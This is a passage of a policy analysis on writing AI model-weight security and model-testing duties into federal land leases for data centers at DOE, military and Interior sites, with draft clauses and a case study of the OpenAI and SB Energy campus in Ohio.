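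One likely reason is that DOE adapted its terms from leases for power plants. In its April 2025 request for information, DOE gave an earlier program for generating clean energy on its land as an example of possible terms. The Oak Ridge request still shows traces of such projects in a form about past work, which required bidders for an AI data center to state the "Project Generation Type (e.g., Solar, Wind, etc.)". A solar farm can damage a wetland or have a Chinese investor, but it doesn't create the risk that someone will steal model weights or use a model to write a computer virus.

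This can't be the whole explanation, because DOE also drew on Biden's order. It reused the order's wording on costs but left out the AI duties. DOE may have considered and rejected those duties, or seen no reason to revive them after Trump repealed the order.

One of the Department of Energy's (DOE) stated aims for the lease was to follow "best commercial practices", so a developer could object that private landlords don't ask to test their tenants' AI models. Another aim was to minimize risk to the government, which supports asking for such tests. DOE also promoted the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease", because it gave companies a chance to work with the national laboratories. If DOE expects a closer relationship with its tenants than an ordinary landlord would have, it can reasonably ask more of them.

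### Idaho, Paducah and Savannah River

DOE's terms for the other three sites look broadly similar, and published accounts of them don't mention model weights or AI testing either.

| Site | Length | Payment and services | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 10 or more years of operation, then possible renewals | Mainly cash; offers in kind allowed | "Secure" infrastructure among DOE's aims |
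| Oak Ridge | 20 to 30 years, then possible renewals | Rent left open; offers in kind where the law allows | Security plan; reviews throughout the lease |
| Paducah | "Long-term" | DOE may supply site services and charge for them | Security plan; national security check on foreign ties |
| Savannah River | "Long-term", in phases | No published figure | Security evaluation before the project can go ahead |

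Holland & Knight reports that DOE would consider renewing an Idaho lease only after a formal review. DOE could use that review to replace outdated security standards or add tests for abilities that no model had when the lease began. But AI changes too quickly to wait ten years for those updates, so the lease would still need a way to update its terms sooner.

DOE has also encouraged its existing tenants in Idaho to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory, according to Hogan Lovells. Such a contract might conveniently cover practical arrangements, such as having laboratory staff test the data center's defenses. But the lease would have to require the contract, or the tenant could decline to sign.

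At Paducah, DOE had to approve any transfer of rights to a company under foreign influence, according to Sweetspot's summary of the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. Leases involving foreign owners would also go through a security review. The summary doesn't mention the broader right DOE had at Oak Ridge to approve every transfer or sublease. If the final Paducah lease covers only foreign transfers, Brookfield could transfer a building to an American AI company without consulting DOE about the company's models. DOE had not signed the lease by late August 2026, so the broader right would be easy to add.

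The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for Savannah River offered a lease to build, own, run and eventually dismantle a data center and its power supply. It set a deadline of January 9, 2026, five weeks after the original one. NNSA later chose Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. If NNSA releases the land in stages, it could make each new stage depend on how well Amentum and its customers had protected the previous one. A developer would probably care more about losing the next stage than about a modest fine.

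### A draft security duty

Biden's order would have instructed DOE to use clauses like the two below. Now that the order has been repealed, DOE would have to rely on its own leasing powers. The drafts are written for a lease like the one at Oak Ridge, with the site developer as the "Lessee". The deadlines are suggestions.

> 1. The Lessee shall not let any company (an "AI Company") train or run AI models on the Premises until DOE has approved that company's plan for protecting its model weights. DOE shall answer within 45 days.
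> 2. The plan shall list the models it protects, cover unfinished and modified copies of them, and meet RAND's Security Level 3, or a NIST standard that DOE adopts in its place with one year's notice.
> 3. Before the AI Company first stores listed weights on the Premises, and every year afterward, a DOE-approved tester shall try to steal a harmless substitute for them. The tester shall send its full findings to DOE and the AI Company on the same day.
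> 4. The AI Company shall report any unauthorized access to listed weights within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve the relevant logs.
> 5. The AI Company shall erase or destroy every drive that has held listed weights before the drive leaves its control.
> 6. The AI Company shall sign this clause, and DOE may enforce it directly against the AI Company.

The legal basis for this clause is fairly strong. Section 161g lets DOE lease the land and doesn't restrict the terms, and the Oak Ridge bidders already had to address cyber and physical risks in a security plan. DOE would mainly specify what the plan must protect. The clause's first paragraph applies to any company that trains or runs models on the land, so it would cover customers whether they have a service contract or a sublease.

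DOE could check compliance through a yearly test in which a tester tries to steal the model weights, which gives better evidence than a document describing the AI company's defenses. The tester would target a substitute file, because taking the real weights would create the risk the test is meant to prevent. If the tester sent the findings to DOE and the company at the same time, the company could not edit them before DOE saw them.

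The list is the weak point because an AI company might leave off a valuable model to save money, and DOE would have trouble noticing. DOE could require the list to include every unpublished model above a certain size, but size is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A signed statement from a senior executive would help. Even a complete list would leave copies at other sites unprotected, since the clause applies only to weights on the federal land.

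Developers could reasonably object to the first paragraph because they would be paying for an expensive building while DOE decided whether their customer could move in. The 45-day deadline limits the delay, but DOE could still reject a plan on the last day. A developer could reduce this risk by getting its main customer's plan approved during the construction period, which would have been one to two years at Oak Ridge.

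### A draft safety duty

> 1. The AI Company shall not use the Premises to run a New Model, except to train or test it, until the AI Company has given CAISI access to the model for 30 days.
> 2. A "New Model" is one that the AI Company has reason to believe is more capable than every model it has already given to CAISI, either in general or in biology, chemistry or hacking.
> 3. If, within those 30 days, CAISI tells DOE and the AI Company in writing that the model could cause serious harm through one of those abilities or by escaping its operators' control, the AI Company shall not run it on the Premises until it has added safeguards and CAISI has found them adequate. CAISI shall give its reasons and shall finish each new test within 15 days.
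> 4. If CAISI misses a deadline, the AI Company may run the model.
> 5. Every three months, a senior officer of the AI Company shall certify to DOE which models the company ran on the Premises.
> 6. The AI Company shall sign this clause, and DOE may enforce it directly against the AI Company.

DOE could base this clause on section 161g and its right to decide what the land may be used for. That basis is weaker here than for the security duty, because DOE has never told bidders that their customers' models would need testing. If DOE could lease the site under the DOE Organization Act, it could also argue that the duty promotes national security. The clause is meant to stay close to that purpose, so it covers only a few severe dangers. It wouldn't let CAISI block a model for giving bad financial advice or expressing unwelcome political opinions.

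A dated letter from CAISI would prove that the AI company had submitted a model. DOE could compare these letters with the executive's list of models and ask for system logs if something looked wrong. DOE would first need an agreement with the Commerce Department, because CAISI is part of Commerce and a lease can't oblige it to test anything. The fourth paragraph protects the AI company if CAISI is too busy to test a model, but it also lets that model through untested.

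An AI company's strongest objection would be to the third paragraph, which would let a few officials keep its most valuable product off a campus it was paying for. The officials might be too cautious, or a future administration might use "serious harm" as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. Requiring written reasons makes such abuse harder but doesn't prevent it. DOE could offer a quick appeal to an independent panel of experts, although the panel would need access to secret information about weapons and hacking to judge some cases.

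The clause is also easy to avoid. It restricts running the model on one piece of land, so the AI company could run an untested model in Texas and move it to the federal site a month later, once CAISI had finished testing it. The testing would still be worthwhile if the company did its most advanced research at the federal site, because moving that work would be slow and expensive. The clause would be little more than an inconvenience for a company with plenty of computers elsewhere.

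## Whether lease terms reach the AI company: the Ohio case

DOE's old Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, at Piketon in southern Ohio, is the best available test of whether a duty in a federal lease would reach the company that trains the models, because DOE has not announced a leading AI company for any of its other sites. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build a data center campus partly on the plant site and partly on private farmland beside it. OpenAI has agreed to rent most of the campus. It might be able to avoid DOE's lease terms by using computers in a building on the farmland, without needing any in another state.

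### The chain from DOE to OpenAI

In November 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) gave notice in *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025) that it intended to lease 189 acres of the plant, but it did not name a tenant. The Secretaries of Energy and Commerce broke ground there with SB Energy on March 20, 2026, and a Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet called the tenant "an SB Energy-affiliated entity". The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), a routine environmental form, names the affiliate as Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC. A DOE official wrote on the form on April 29 that the company "has leased" the land, so the parties had signed by then. An industry directory, Baxtel's *SB Energy*, dates the lease to February.

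On August 17, five months after the groundbreaking, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years, in data centers that SB Energy will build, own and operate. That is nearly eight times the capacity of the New Carlisle campus, the largest in the country in November 2026. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to last until 2032. It wants the capacity for "frontier training" as well as for its products, so it may keep unreleased models in these buildings, where security duties would matter most.

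According to Baxtel, 17 subsidiaries of SB Energy signed 17 leases with an OpenAI affiliate, one for each building. The leases are triple-net, so the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as the rent. SB Energy will deliver each building with its power and cooling in place, ready for racks of computers.

A duty in DOE's lease would first bind Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC. It would then have to pass to the OpenAI affiliate that rents the building, and from there to whichever part of OpenAI controls the model weights. Nobody has announced a contract between DOE and OpenAI, although OpenAI says it is "working with" the department.

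Nvidia will supply all the AI computing equipment and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has also guaranteed part of the value of OpenAI's leases. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, if OpenAI stopped paying rent, or went bankrupt and defaulted, the owners could rent the buildings to someone else or sell them. Nvidia would generally pay the difference between what they recovered and a guaranteed minimum, up to $105 billion in total, and OpenAI would have to repay Nvidia. Nvidia had earlier considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and SB Energy (2026) says Nvidia has an option on the other 3.75.

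Nvidia could also take over a lease itself or help find a new tenant, so a drafter can't assume that OpenAI will occupy the buildings for all 20 years. If DOE wrote a duty that named only OpenAI, that duty would not bind the next company to train models there.

### How SB Energy got the land

DOE held competitions for the four sites it chose in July 2025, but its announcements about Portsmouth mention no competition for the land. They describe a "unique public-private partnership" that grew out of a trade deal.

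In February 2026 the Trump administration announced the first projects under its trade and investment agreement with Japan. They included a 9.2-gigawatt gas power complex near Portsmouth, for which officials had picked SB Energy, according to the trade magazine POWER. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Japanese partnership "a direct result" of the president's trade policies. DOE had proposed leasing the 189 acres three months before the trade announcement. It may already have had SB Energy in mind, or it may have been preparing the land for any interested developer.

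DOE had no competing offers to check SB Energy's claims against. But the government contributed much more to this deal than land. The Commerce Department, a partner in the deal, was arranging the money for the power plants, and it also employed the CAISI staff who could have evaluated the future tenant's models. DOE's fact sheet lists what SB Energy promised in return on electricity, cleanup and community funding. It lists no promises about protecting model weights or testing models.

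The choice of SB Energy also suggests that DOE will change even its strictest entry requirements from one site to the next when it wants a deal. At Oak Ridge, only companies with majority American ownership and control could bid. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, would probably have failed that test. Japan is an ally, and DOE may have put other safeguards into the Portsmouth lease, so the choice is not evidence of carelessness.

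### What DOE has disclosed about its lease

DOE does not appear to have published the Portsmouth lease. The best public description is in the April form. In the lease's first phase, the tenant studies whether it can build on the land and what permits and designs it would need. The tenant must also substantially complete an environmental assessment of the premises. DOE describes the intended use as "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Cloud data centers", which is broad enough to cover any model OpenAI might want to run.

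The form contains nothing about AI security or safety, but an environmental official had no reason to discuss either. The fact sheet is better evidence because DOE used it to advertise what it had won from SB Energy, and a duty to test advanced AI models would have been unusual enough to mention. The lease may well include an ordinary site security plan, as DOE required at Oak Ridge, which DOE might have seen no point in publicizing.

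DOE used a different law at Portsmouth than at Oak Ridge. The November notice cites the Hall Amendment, another name for the leasing power in the DOE Organization Act. DOE can therefore cite that law's national security wording to support AI duties, but it must also respect the ten-year limit. The April form refers to the lease's "initial term", so the Portsmouth lease probably has an option to renew.

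An initial term that began in 2026 would end by 2036, while OpenAI's 20 years in a building finished in 2028 would run to 2048. If DOE kept any say over the renewal, it would have a chance to update the terms partway through OpenAI's stay. SB Energy's lenders would instead want a renewal that the tenant can claim without DOE's agreement.

DOE may also have an earlier opportunity. It calls the 189 acres "Batch 1", which implies that it expects to lease more of the 3,475-acre site. In August, months after the form recorded a lease as signed, a DOE spokesman was still talking about completing leases at Portsmouth, and he may have meant later batches. DOE could attach AI duties to later leases without reopening the first one.

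### Where OpenAI's buildings will stand

In March, the Department of Energy expected work to begin with "an initial phase on 189 acres", according to its *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). SB Energy's filings since then have mostly concerned other land.

In a May 28 permit application to Ohio's environmental agency, the company placed the entire 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, reported that most of it was farmland north and east of the plant, which SB Energy had options to buy. SB Energy gave a larger figure to the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates permits for big projects. Its filing, *Portsmouth Data Center*, puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land "adjacent to the existing DOE site" and requests no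 permitting support from DOE. By November the government's summary, the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), had changed to describe two data center buildings on about 1,300 private acres.

*OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's buildings would be on the federal site, at least at first. An SB Energy spokesperson told Forster that there would be one campus, not two, with data centers on both federal and private land and a combined total of 10 gigawatts. The company had not decided how much capacity would go on each. OpenAI mentions both private land and "remediated land controlled by the Department of Energy".

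The filings may overstate the private share. SB Energy wrote them to get permission to disturb streams and wetlands on private property, so it had little reason to describe what it might build on DOE's side. Still, 189 acres can hold only a small part of this campus. Baxtel reports that SB Energy leased the land for one of 17 buildings. If the buildings are the same size, that one would have about 470 megawatts of computing capacity, or 6 percent of what OpenAI is renting. Even a perfect AI clause in the DOE lease would then not apply to the other 94 percent.

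SB Energy has reasons to use more federal land. Forster notes that it would pay no property tax there, because DOE owns the land, and that neighbors are used to heavy industry on the site. But the cleanup will continue into the next decade, and Forster could not establish how much of the land is ready for building. The county is also considering tax exemptions for every building on the campus, which would remove part of the advantage of federal land. Because the choice is this close, a costly AI duty that applied only on DOE land could persuade SB Energy to put its next building on farmland instead.

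The table shows who would owe each duty, depending on where a building stands. It assumes that the Portsmouth lease resembles the one DOE offered at Oak Ridge, and that DOE then adds AI duties in different ways.

| Duty | Building on DOE land | Building across the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a site security plan | SB Energy's subsidiary | Nobody |
| Use the land only as DOE permits | SB Energy's subsidiary; OpenAI could lose the building over a breach | Nobody |
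| Protect model weights, in a clause for DOE's tenant alone | SB Energy's subsidiary, which has no weights | Nobody |
| Protect model weights, with a flow-down clause | The OpenAI affiliate renting the building | Nobody |
| Test models, in a separate agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the agreement isn't limited to DOE land |
| Either AI duty, in terms for the whole campus | Every company that signs | Every company that signs |

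The buildings on either side of the fence will share power lines and probably a network, so OpenAI's engineers could easily move a model remotely from a regulated building to an unregulated one. If OpenAI trained one model across both kinds of building, the same weights would be in both at once.

### Passing the duty down through the leases

The most familiar fix is a flow-down clause in DOE's lease, under which the OpenAI affiliate would accept the AI duties when it rented a building on federal land.

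A flow-down clause is attractive because DOE doesn't need to know who the AI company will be. When DOE leased the 189 acres, nobody had announced a customer. A clause in that lease would have required SB Energy to include certain terms in its August contract with OpenAI, and the two companies could have settled the cost along with the rent. The clause would also apply to a replacement tenant if OpenAI defaulted. It might even help SB Energy negotiate with a difficult customer, because SB Energy could say that the government required the terms.

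Government purchasing offers a precedent, since the Defense Department requires its contractors to pass rules on protecting sensitive data to their subcontractors. But those contractors pay their subcontractors and can take their business elsewhere. In Ohio, SB Energy would have to impose duties on the customer that pays it rent.

SB Energy is badly placed to enforce safety terms against OpenAI. It told investors in its stock market filing that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both a tenant and a shareholder, according to Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only about $139 million, mostly from its older energy business. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* reports that it had $430 billion of data center business booked for future years. A landlord in that position would be slow to complain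 about an untested model, let alone evict the company running it.

DOE would therefore need the power to act against OpenAI directly. Normally it couldn't sue over a contract between SB Energy and OpenAI, because it isn't a party to it. A sentence in OpenAI's lease could give DOE the right to enforce the AI duties.

They would also have to check which company was signing. An affiliate that exists to rent buildings may have no models, no security staff and little money, so its promise to protect "its" model weights might have no effect. The clause should cover weights belonging to any company in the OpenAI group, and the company that controls the weights should sign or guarantee the promise.

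A security duty would also be hard to assign because no single company controls everything it covers. SB Energy will operate the building, OpenAI will presumably decide who can use its models, and Nvidia will supply the chips and networking equipment. If a thief entered through an unlocked loading dock and stole a storage drive, SB Energy could blame OpenAI for leaving the weights on it unprotected, and OpenAI could blame SB Energy for the door. A clause that passed "all security obligations" from one company to the next would invite that dispute. It would be better to make SB Energy responsible for the doors and guards, OpenAI responsible for the weights and access logs, and both responsible for reporting incidents.

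A flow-down clause would now be harder to add for the first 189 acres because DOE and OpenAI have each already signed a lease. Adding it would require the consent of DOE's tenant and OpenAI, and perhaps of Nvidia, which agreed to its guarantee on the existing terms. Including the clause in a lease for the next batch of land would be much easier. Even a well-drafted clause would apply only on DOE's land.

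### A separate agreement with OpenAI

DOE could instead sign a contract with OpenAI itself. A contract suits obligations about the model better than a lease does, because OpenAI controls the weights and decides when to release a model. The contract could still apply when OpenAI moves a model off the DOE site or runs it at another campus. OpenAI also rents a data center campus in Milam County, Texas, from SB Energy, according to SB Energy's prospectus as quoted by Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows stock offerings. Under such a contract, OpenAI couldn't avoid a testing duty by running the model there.

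OpenAI already has a testing agreement with CAISI, but it cooperates by choice. A new agreement could make that cooperation a condition of using federal land, so OpenAI would risk losing the use of that land if it withdrew from the tests. OpenAI might object that a second agreement would only add paperwork, but the existing one does not carry that risk.

OpenAI may need a reason to sign, since it already has its leases and most of its capacity may be on private land. DOE could offer something OpenAI could badly want, which is the right to stay in the building if SB Energy's subsidiary loses the land. A company that rents from a leaseholder usually loses its space when the leaseholder loses the land, so if the subsidiary broke its lease and DOE ended it, OpenAI might have to leave through no fault of its own. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion in computing hardware per gigawatt, a 470-megawatt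 building would contain about $14 billion of equipment.

Large tenants in this situation commonly ask the landowner for a non-disturbance agreement, a written promise that they can stay if their immediate landlord defaults. OpenAI or its financial backers may want one from DOE. DOE could then deal with OpenAI directly and offer the agreement in exchange for an AI duty. If DOE has already given the promise and asked for nothing, it has lost one of its better opportunities to obtain that duty.

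DOE also controls the plant's water system, which the project hopes to use, but this gives DOE limited leverage because OpenAI could probably get enough water elsewhere. The company plans closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and expects the campus's ongoing water use to be about the same as that of an office building with a similar number of people.

A separate agreement would bind only OpenAI. If Nvidia took over the lease and brought in another AI company, that company would start with no duties. DOE could prevent this by requiring every later occupant of its land to sign the same agreement before moving in, but the ground lease would still need a short flow-down clause to impose that requirement. On private land, SB Energy would have to agree to impose it.

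OpenAI could also object that the agreement is unfair, because it would regulate the company's models everywhere just because it rents one building on federal land, while a competitor with private campuses would face no such duty. DOE could limit the agreement to models that OpenAI trains or stores at Piketon, on either side of the fence. That limit would be easier to defend, but OpenAI could then keep its most sensitive models in Texas.

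### Terms for the whole campus

The county government has already drafted terms that apply on both sides of the fence. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published a term sheet for a development agreement with SB Energy, covering several thousand acres "at and around" the campus. The county defines "the Company" to include SB Energy's affiliates and the project's owners, "tenants, operators, successors and assigns". It names OpenAI as the tenant and expects up to 17 buildings. The terms mainly concern payments to local governments. The county was still inviting public comments, so SB Energy has not yet agreed to them.

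DOE could use this approach for AI duties. If the terms covered the whole campus, SB Energy would gain nothing by moving a building a few hundred yards, and nobody would need to work out which part of a training run took place on federal land. Security would also improve, because one set of rules could cover the cables between buildings. A company that replaced OpenAI would count as a successor.

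A contract between DOE and SB Energy can't bind OpenAI just by defining "the Company" to include tenants. OpenAI would have to sign it, or SB Energy would have to promise to get OpenAI's agreement and accept a penalty for failing. Once SB Energy had bought the private land, it could also record restrictions against it that would apply to later owners. Courts regularly enforce such restrictions when they concern the land itself, such as limits on what someone may build. It is much more doubtful that they would enforce a duty to let CAISI test a piece of software.

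SB Energy's best argument against terms for the whole campus would be that DOE has leased only 189 acres and is seeking a say over thousands more that it doesn't own. SB Energy could also threaten to build without the federal land, and the threat would be believable because its May application placed the full 10 gigawatts on private property. If it did, DOE would get neither a data center on its land nor AI duties anywhere on the campus.

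But the government has contributed to the whole campus, not just the part on its own land. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for the gas plants under the agreement with Japan. Those plants will help power the data centers both on and off federal land, and SB Energy could replace 189 acres more easily than $33.3 billion in funding. Duties covering the whole campus would therefore have fitted better in the agreement for that funding than in a ground lease.

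Commerce would now have to reopen a deal that both governments have celebrated, but the project is at an early stage. SB Energy said in its stock market filing that the Ohio campus was not yet under construction, Latitude Media reports. In October the company said it would start clearing and grading within weeks, according to Baxtel. Officials could still ask for duties that don't change the buildings, such as reporting the theft of model weights within 72 hours or giving CAISI early access to new models. SB Energy could accept those duties on both sides of the fence, provided OpenAI agreed. Officials would have to give SB Energy any requirement for shielded rooms or special entrances before it finished designing the buildings.

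## Leases on military and Interior Department land

Since October 2025, the Army and the Air Force have offered land on at least 19 bases, under a different law from DOE's. A developer on an Army base would find it harder to avoid the lease's terms than SB Energy would in Ohio, where the company can build on the farmland beside the 189 acres it leases under DOE's terms. At Fort Bliss in Texas, the Army has offered 1,384 acres, more than one and a half times the area of the Abilene campus, so an entire data center could fit on federal land under a single lease.

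### What the law requires of a military lease

The military calls these deals enhanced-use leases. Section 2667 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force lease out land that the service is keeping but doesn't need for now. The Secretary can set any terms he thinks will promote the national defense or serve the public interest. He must normally hold a competition if the lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000. Under the U.S. Code's *Real property transactions* section, he must also notify committees of Congress and wait before closing certain large property deals, but the committees don't vote on them.

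By default, a military lease lasts no more than five years and the Secretary can cancel it at any time. Developers are unlikely to spend billions of dollars on those terms. For a longer lease, the Secretary must find that the extra years would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Lenders will probably want a similar finding that removes the Secretary's right to cancel. Security and safety obligations in the lease would make both findings easier to defend. It is hard to explain how a 50-year lease to a private AI company promotes the national defense, but somewhat easier if the company must protect its model weights from foreign spies.

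The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include backup power for the base and other services related to the tenant's activities there, probably including computing time. The lease can't commit the Defense Department to paying more than $500,000 a year, so a military branch that wants a lot of computing has to accept it as rent or buy it under a separate contract. The Army could perhaps also accept rent in the form of access to AI models for government testers, but a site developer could offer that only with its AI customer's consent.

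At least half of the cash rent is reserved for the base where the leased land is located, once Congress appropriates the money. This gives a commander whose base needs repairs a reason to prefer a high rent to a security obligation that would lower it.

The statute also lets tenants build to commercial standards, with "force protection safeguards" suited to the building's location and the activities inside. A developer might cite this provision to resist a requirement for expensive secure construction. The Army could respond that training a model that others may try to steal requires more protection than ordinary data storage. But force protection doesn't usually cover data, so the Army would do better to rely on its general power to set lease terms if it wanted to protect model weights.

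### The Air Force and Army offers

| Offer | Bases | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Robins (Georgia) | Up to 50 years | No bids for Arnold; no announced lease found for the others |
| Army, December 2025 | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Dugway (Utah) | 50 years | Developers chosen for Bliss and Dugway |
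| Air Force, 2026 | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear (Alaska) | No figure found | No announced developer found |
| Army, November 2026 | Blue Grass (Kentucky), Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Tooele (Utah), Sierra (California), McCoy (Wisconsin), Bragg, Hood, Rucker (Alabama), Lewis-McChord (Washington) | 25 years, perhaps longer | Open until January 18, 2027 |

The Air Force went first with its *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), which gave companies a month to respond. Companies had to plan at least $500 million of investment and more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, the thresholds for a Qualifying Project under the July 2025 permitting order. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards Air Force Base, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*.

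The Air Force expected to choose tenants in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. It was still waiting for detailed proposals in May. It received none for Arnold, Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Miller attributed this to the companies' responses but did not give their reasons. The Air Force has meanwhile widened its search to Alaska, where it invited companies to build up to 12 data centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

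The Army is further along. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes the result as a period of exclusive negotiation, not a final deal. The Army expected the first computing at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway two years later.

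Accounts differ on whether the Army has since signed a lease for Fort Bliss. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that Carlyle has one. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026), published in late November, describes negotiations but no final agreement. If EconoTimes is right, the Army can still ask for AI duties at both sites, though it can now bargain with only one company at each.

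The two projects may be fairly small. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article by 李 that draws on Financial Times reporting, puts each at about $2 billion. If that sum leaves out the computers, it would pay for roughly 140 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of costs, less than a tenth of the campus planned for Paducah. The companies could expand later, but a leading AI company is less likely to train its newest model on a campus of that size, and a lease can do most to protect models that are unreleased.

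Neither Carlyle nor CyrusOne is known for training AI models, so a duty to protect weights or test models would have to pass to their customers, as in Ohio.

### Guards, fences and foreign owners

A data center may hold things that spies want, but leasing land on a military base does not necessarily put it behind the base's security. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers* tells companies that its parcels "enjoy the security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property." In the same document, the Air Force promises to make every effort to move the fence and give the data center an entrance separate from base security. Workers would have to meet the base's security requirements only if that proved impossible.

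Moving the fence lets the developer bring in thousands of construction workers without a queue at the gate, and lets the Air Force keep them away from its aircraft. AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers, would also avoid the base's background checks. But the data center would then depend mainly on the tenant's guards, as it would have at Oak Ridge. The Army's November offer likewise makes the developer responsible for security, according to EconoTimes.

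The public notices don't include a foreign-ownership test like the one at Oak Ridge, but the services may still have one, because the detailed terms are in attachments, including a sample Army lease. A good test would identify the investors behind a developer, even one with an American name. Investment funds often raise money abroad, and a foreign government could hold a stake in a data center through one of them.

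The Air Force may buy computing power from its tenants but has not committed to doing so, and it told companies that the data centers would mainly serve commercial customers. By contrast, The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army will receive a dedicated portion of each data center's computing power in exchange for the land, and will use it for weapons systems that use AI and for software that helps commanders make decisions.

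That share gives the Army a direct interest in the tenant's security, but this interest might not help the other customers much. The Army could put its computers in a locked hall with their own network and leave the rest of the campus at whatever security standard the developer chose.

### The Army's preference for top-secret campuses

The Army's November offer has the most demanding security language of these solicitations. It gives first preference to "hardened, physically isolated campuses" built to ICD 705 for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). ICD 705 is the intelligence agencies' directive on rooms that hold their most sensitive material. Unlike the SL5 draft, it requires a government official to accredit a room before anyone uses it for secret work.

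The vault is still only a preference, and a developer that finds it too expensive can bid for the Army's second choice, a large commercial campus for AI. The only target J News Network reports for the campus is that cooling and other equipment should add no more than 15 percent to the electricity the computers use. But bidders must be able to restore the base's electricity within an hour of a blackout, and the Army won't consider a data center without a power plant.

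A Top Secret campus would also protect an unusual set of models. An AI company would probably train its model elsewhere, then bring in a copy for soldiers and intelligence analysts to use. The campus might protect that copy extremely well while thieves targeted the same weights at a commercial data center.

The Army's way of setting lease terms would suit AI security and safety duties better than DOE's. In its first request, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the Army included sample lease clauses and told bidders that the main ones were "not subject to further negotiation." If the samples had contained a duty to protect model weights, every bidder would have had to accept it or not bid. But the request's stated objective was to maximize the Army's financial return, so its real estate officials had little reason to add duties that might reduce the rent.

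### Public land under the Interior Department

The Interior Department has far more land than DOE or the military. Its Bureau of Land Management alone manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. President Trump's July 2025 order told the department to offer sites for data centers, but as of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have selected a developer.

Under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, Interior can grant a lease or a right-of-way. A lease suits a data center because the tenant can build large buildings and stay for decades. A right-of-way lets someone run a power line, a fiber cable or a road across public land. So a company building on a private ranch in Nevada might still need Interior's permission to bring in its electricity.

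Interior would struggle to use that permission to regulate AI. Congress listed the purposes of right-of-way conditions in the 1976 law, including protecting scenery, wildlife, lives and property. The last item is the public interest "in the lands" that the right-of-way crosses or adjoins. Interior could reasonably require a company to bury a cable to spare a migration route. To require a test of the company's models, it would have to argue that Congress also meant to protect lives from dangerous software, or that the models affect the land the cable crosses.

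A lease gives Interior more freedom, because it would be deciding whether a data center should occupy the land at all. It could probably require guards, fences and controlled entry as part of running the site properly. A requirement to protect model weights would be harder to justify, because the law is about managing land and doesn't mention national defense as a purpose of leasing it. Interior could also offer little protection itself. Most of its land is open to hikers and hunters, and it has little experience keeping out determined intruders, except at a few places such as large dams.

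### Comparing the three landlords

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on the statutes and on the terms that each landlord has made public.

| | DOE | Army and Air Force | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal room for security duties | High | High | Medium for the building, low for model weights |
| Legal room for safety duties | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security experience on site | High at working nuclear sites, lower at closed plants | High, but the data center may be outside the fence | Low |
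| Security conditions asked for | Medium: a security plan and continuing checks on foreign ties | Medium: a preference for Top Secret campuses | None found |
| Safety conditions asked for | None found | None found | None found |

Military land provides a slightly stronger basis for security obligations than DOE land. Section 2667, the military leasing law, refers to national defense and sets no ten-year limit on leases, whereas the DOE provision with similar language does. The Defense Department also includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which Nevo wants to carry out practice attacks on AI data centers. DOE would have to get their help from outside the department.

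The military services have so far used this advantage less than DOE has used its weaker one. DOE required a security plan from Oak Ridge bidders, while the Army has only expressed a preference, which bidders can ignore.

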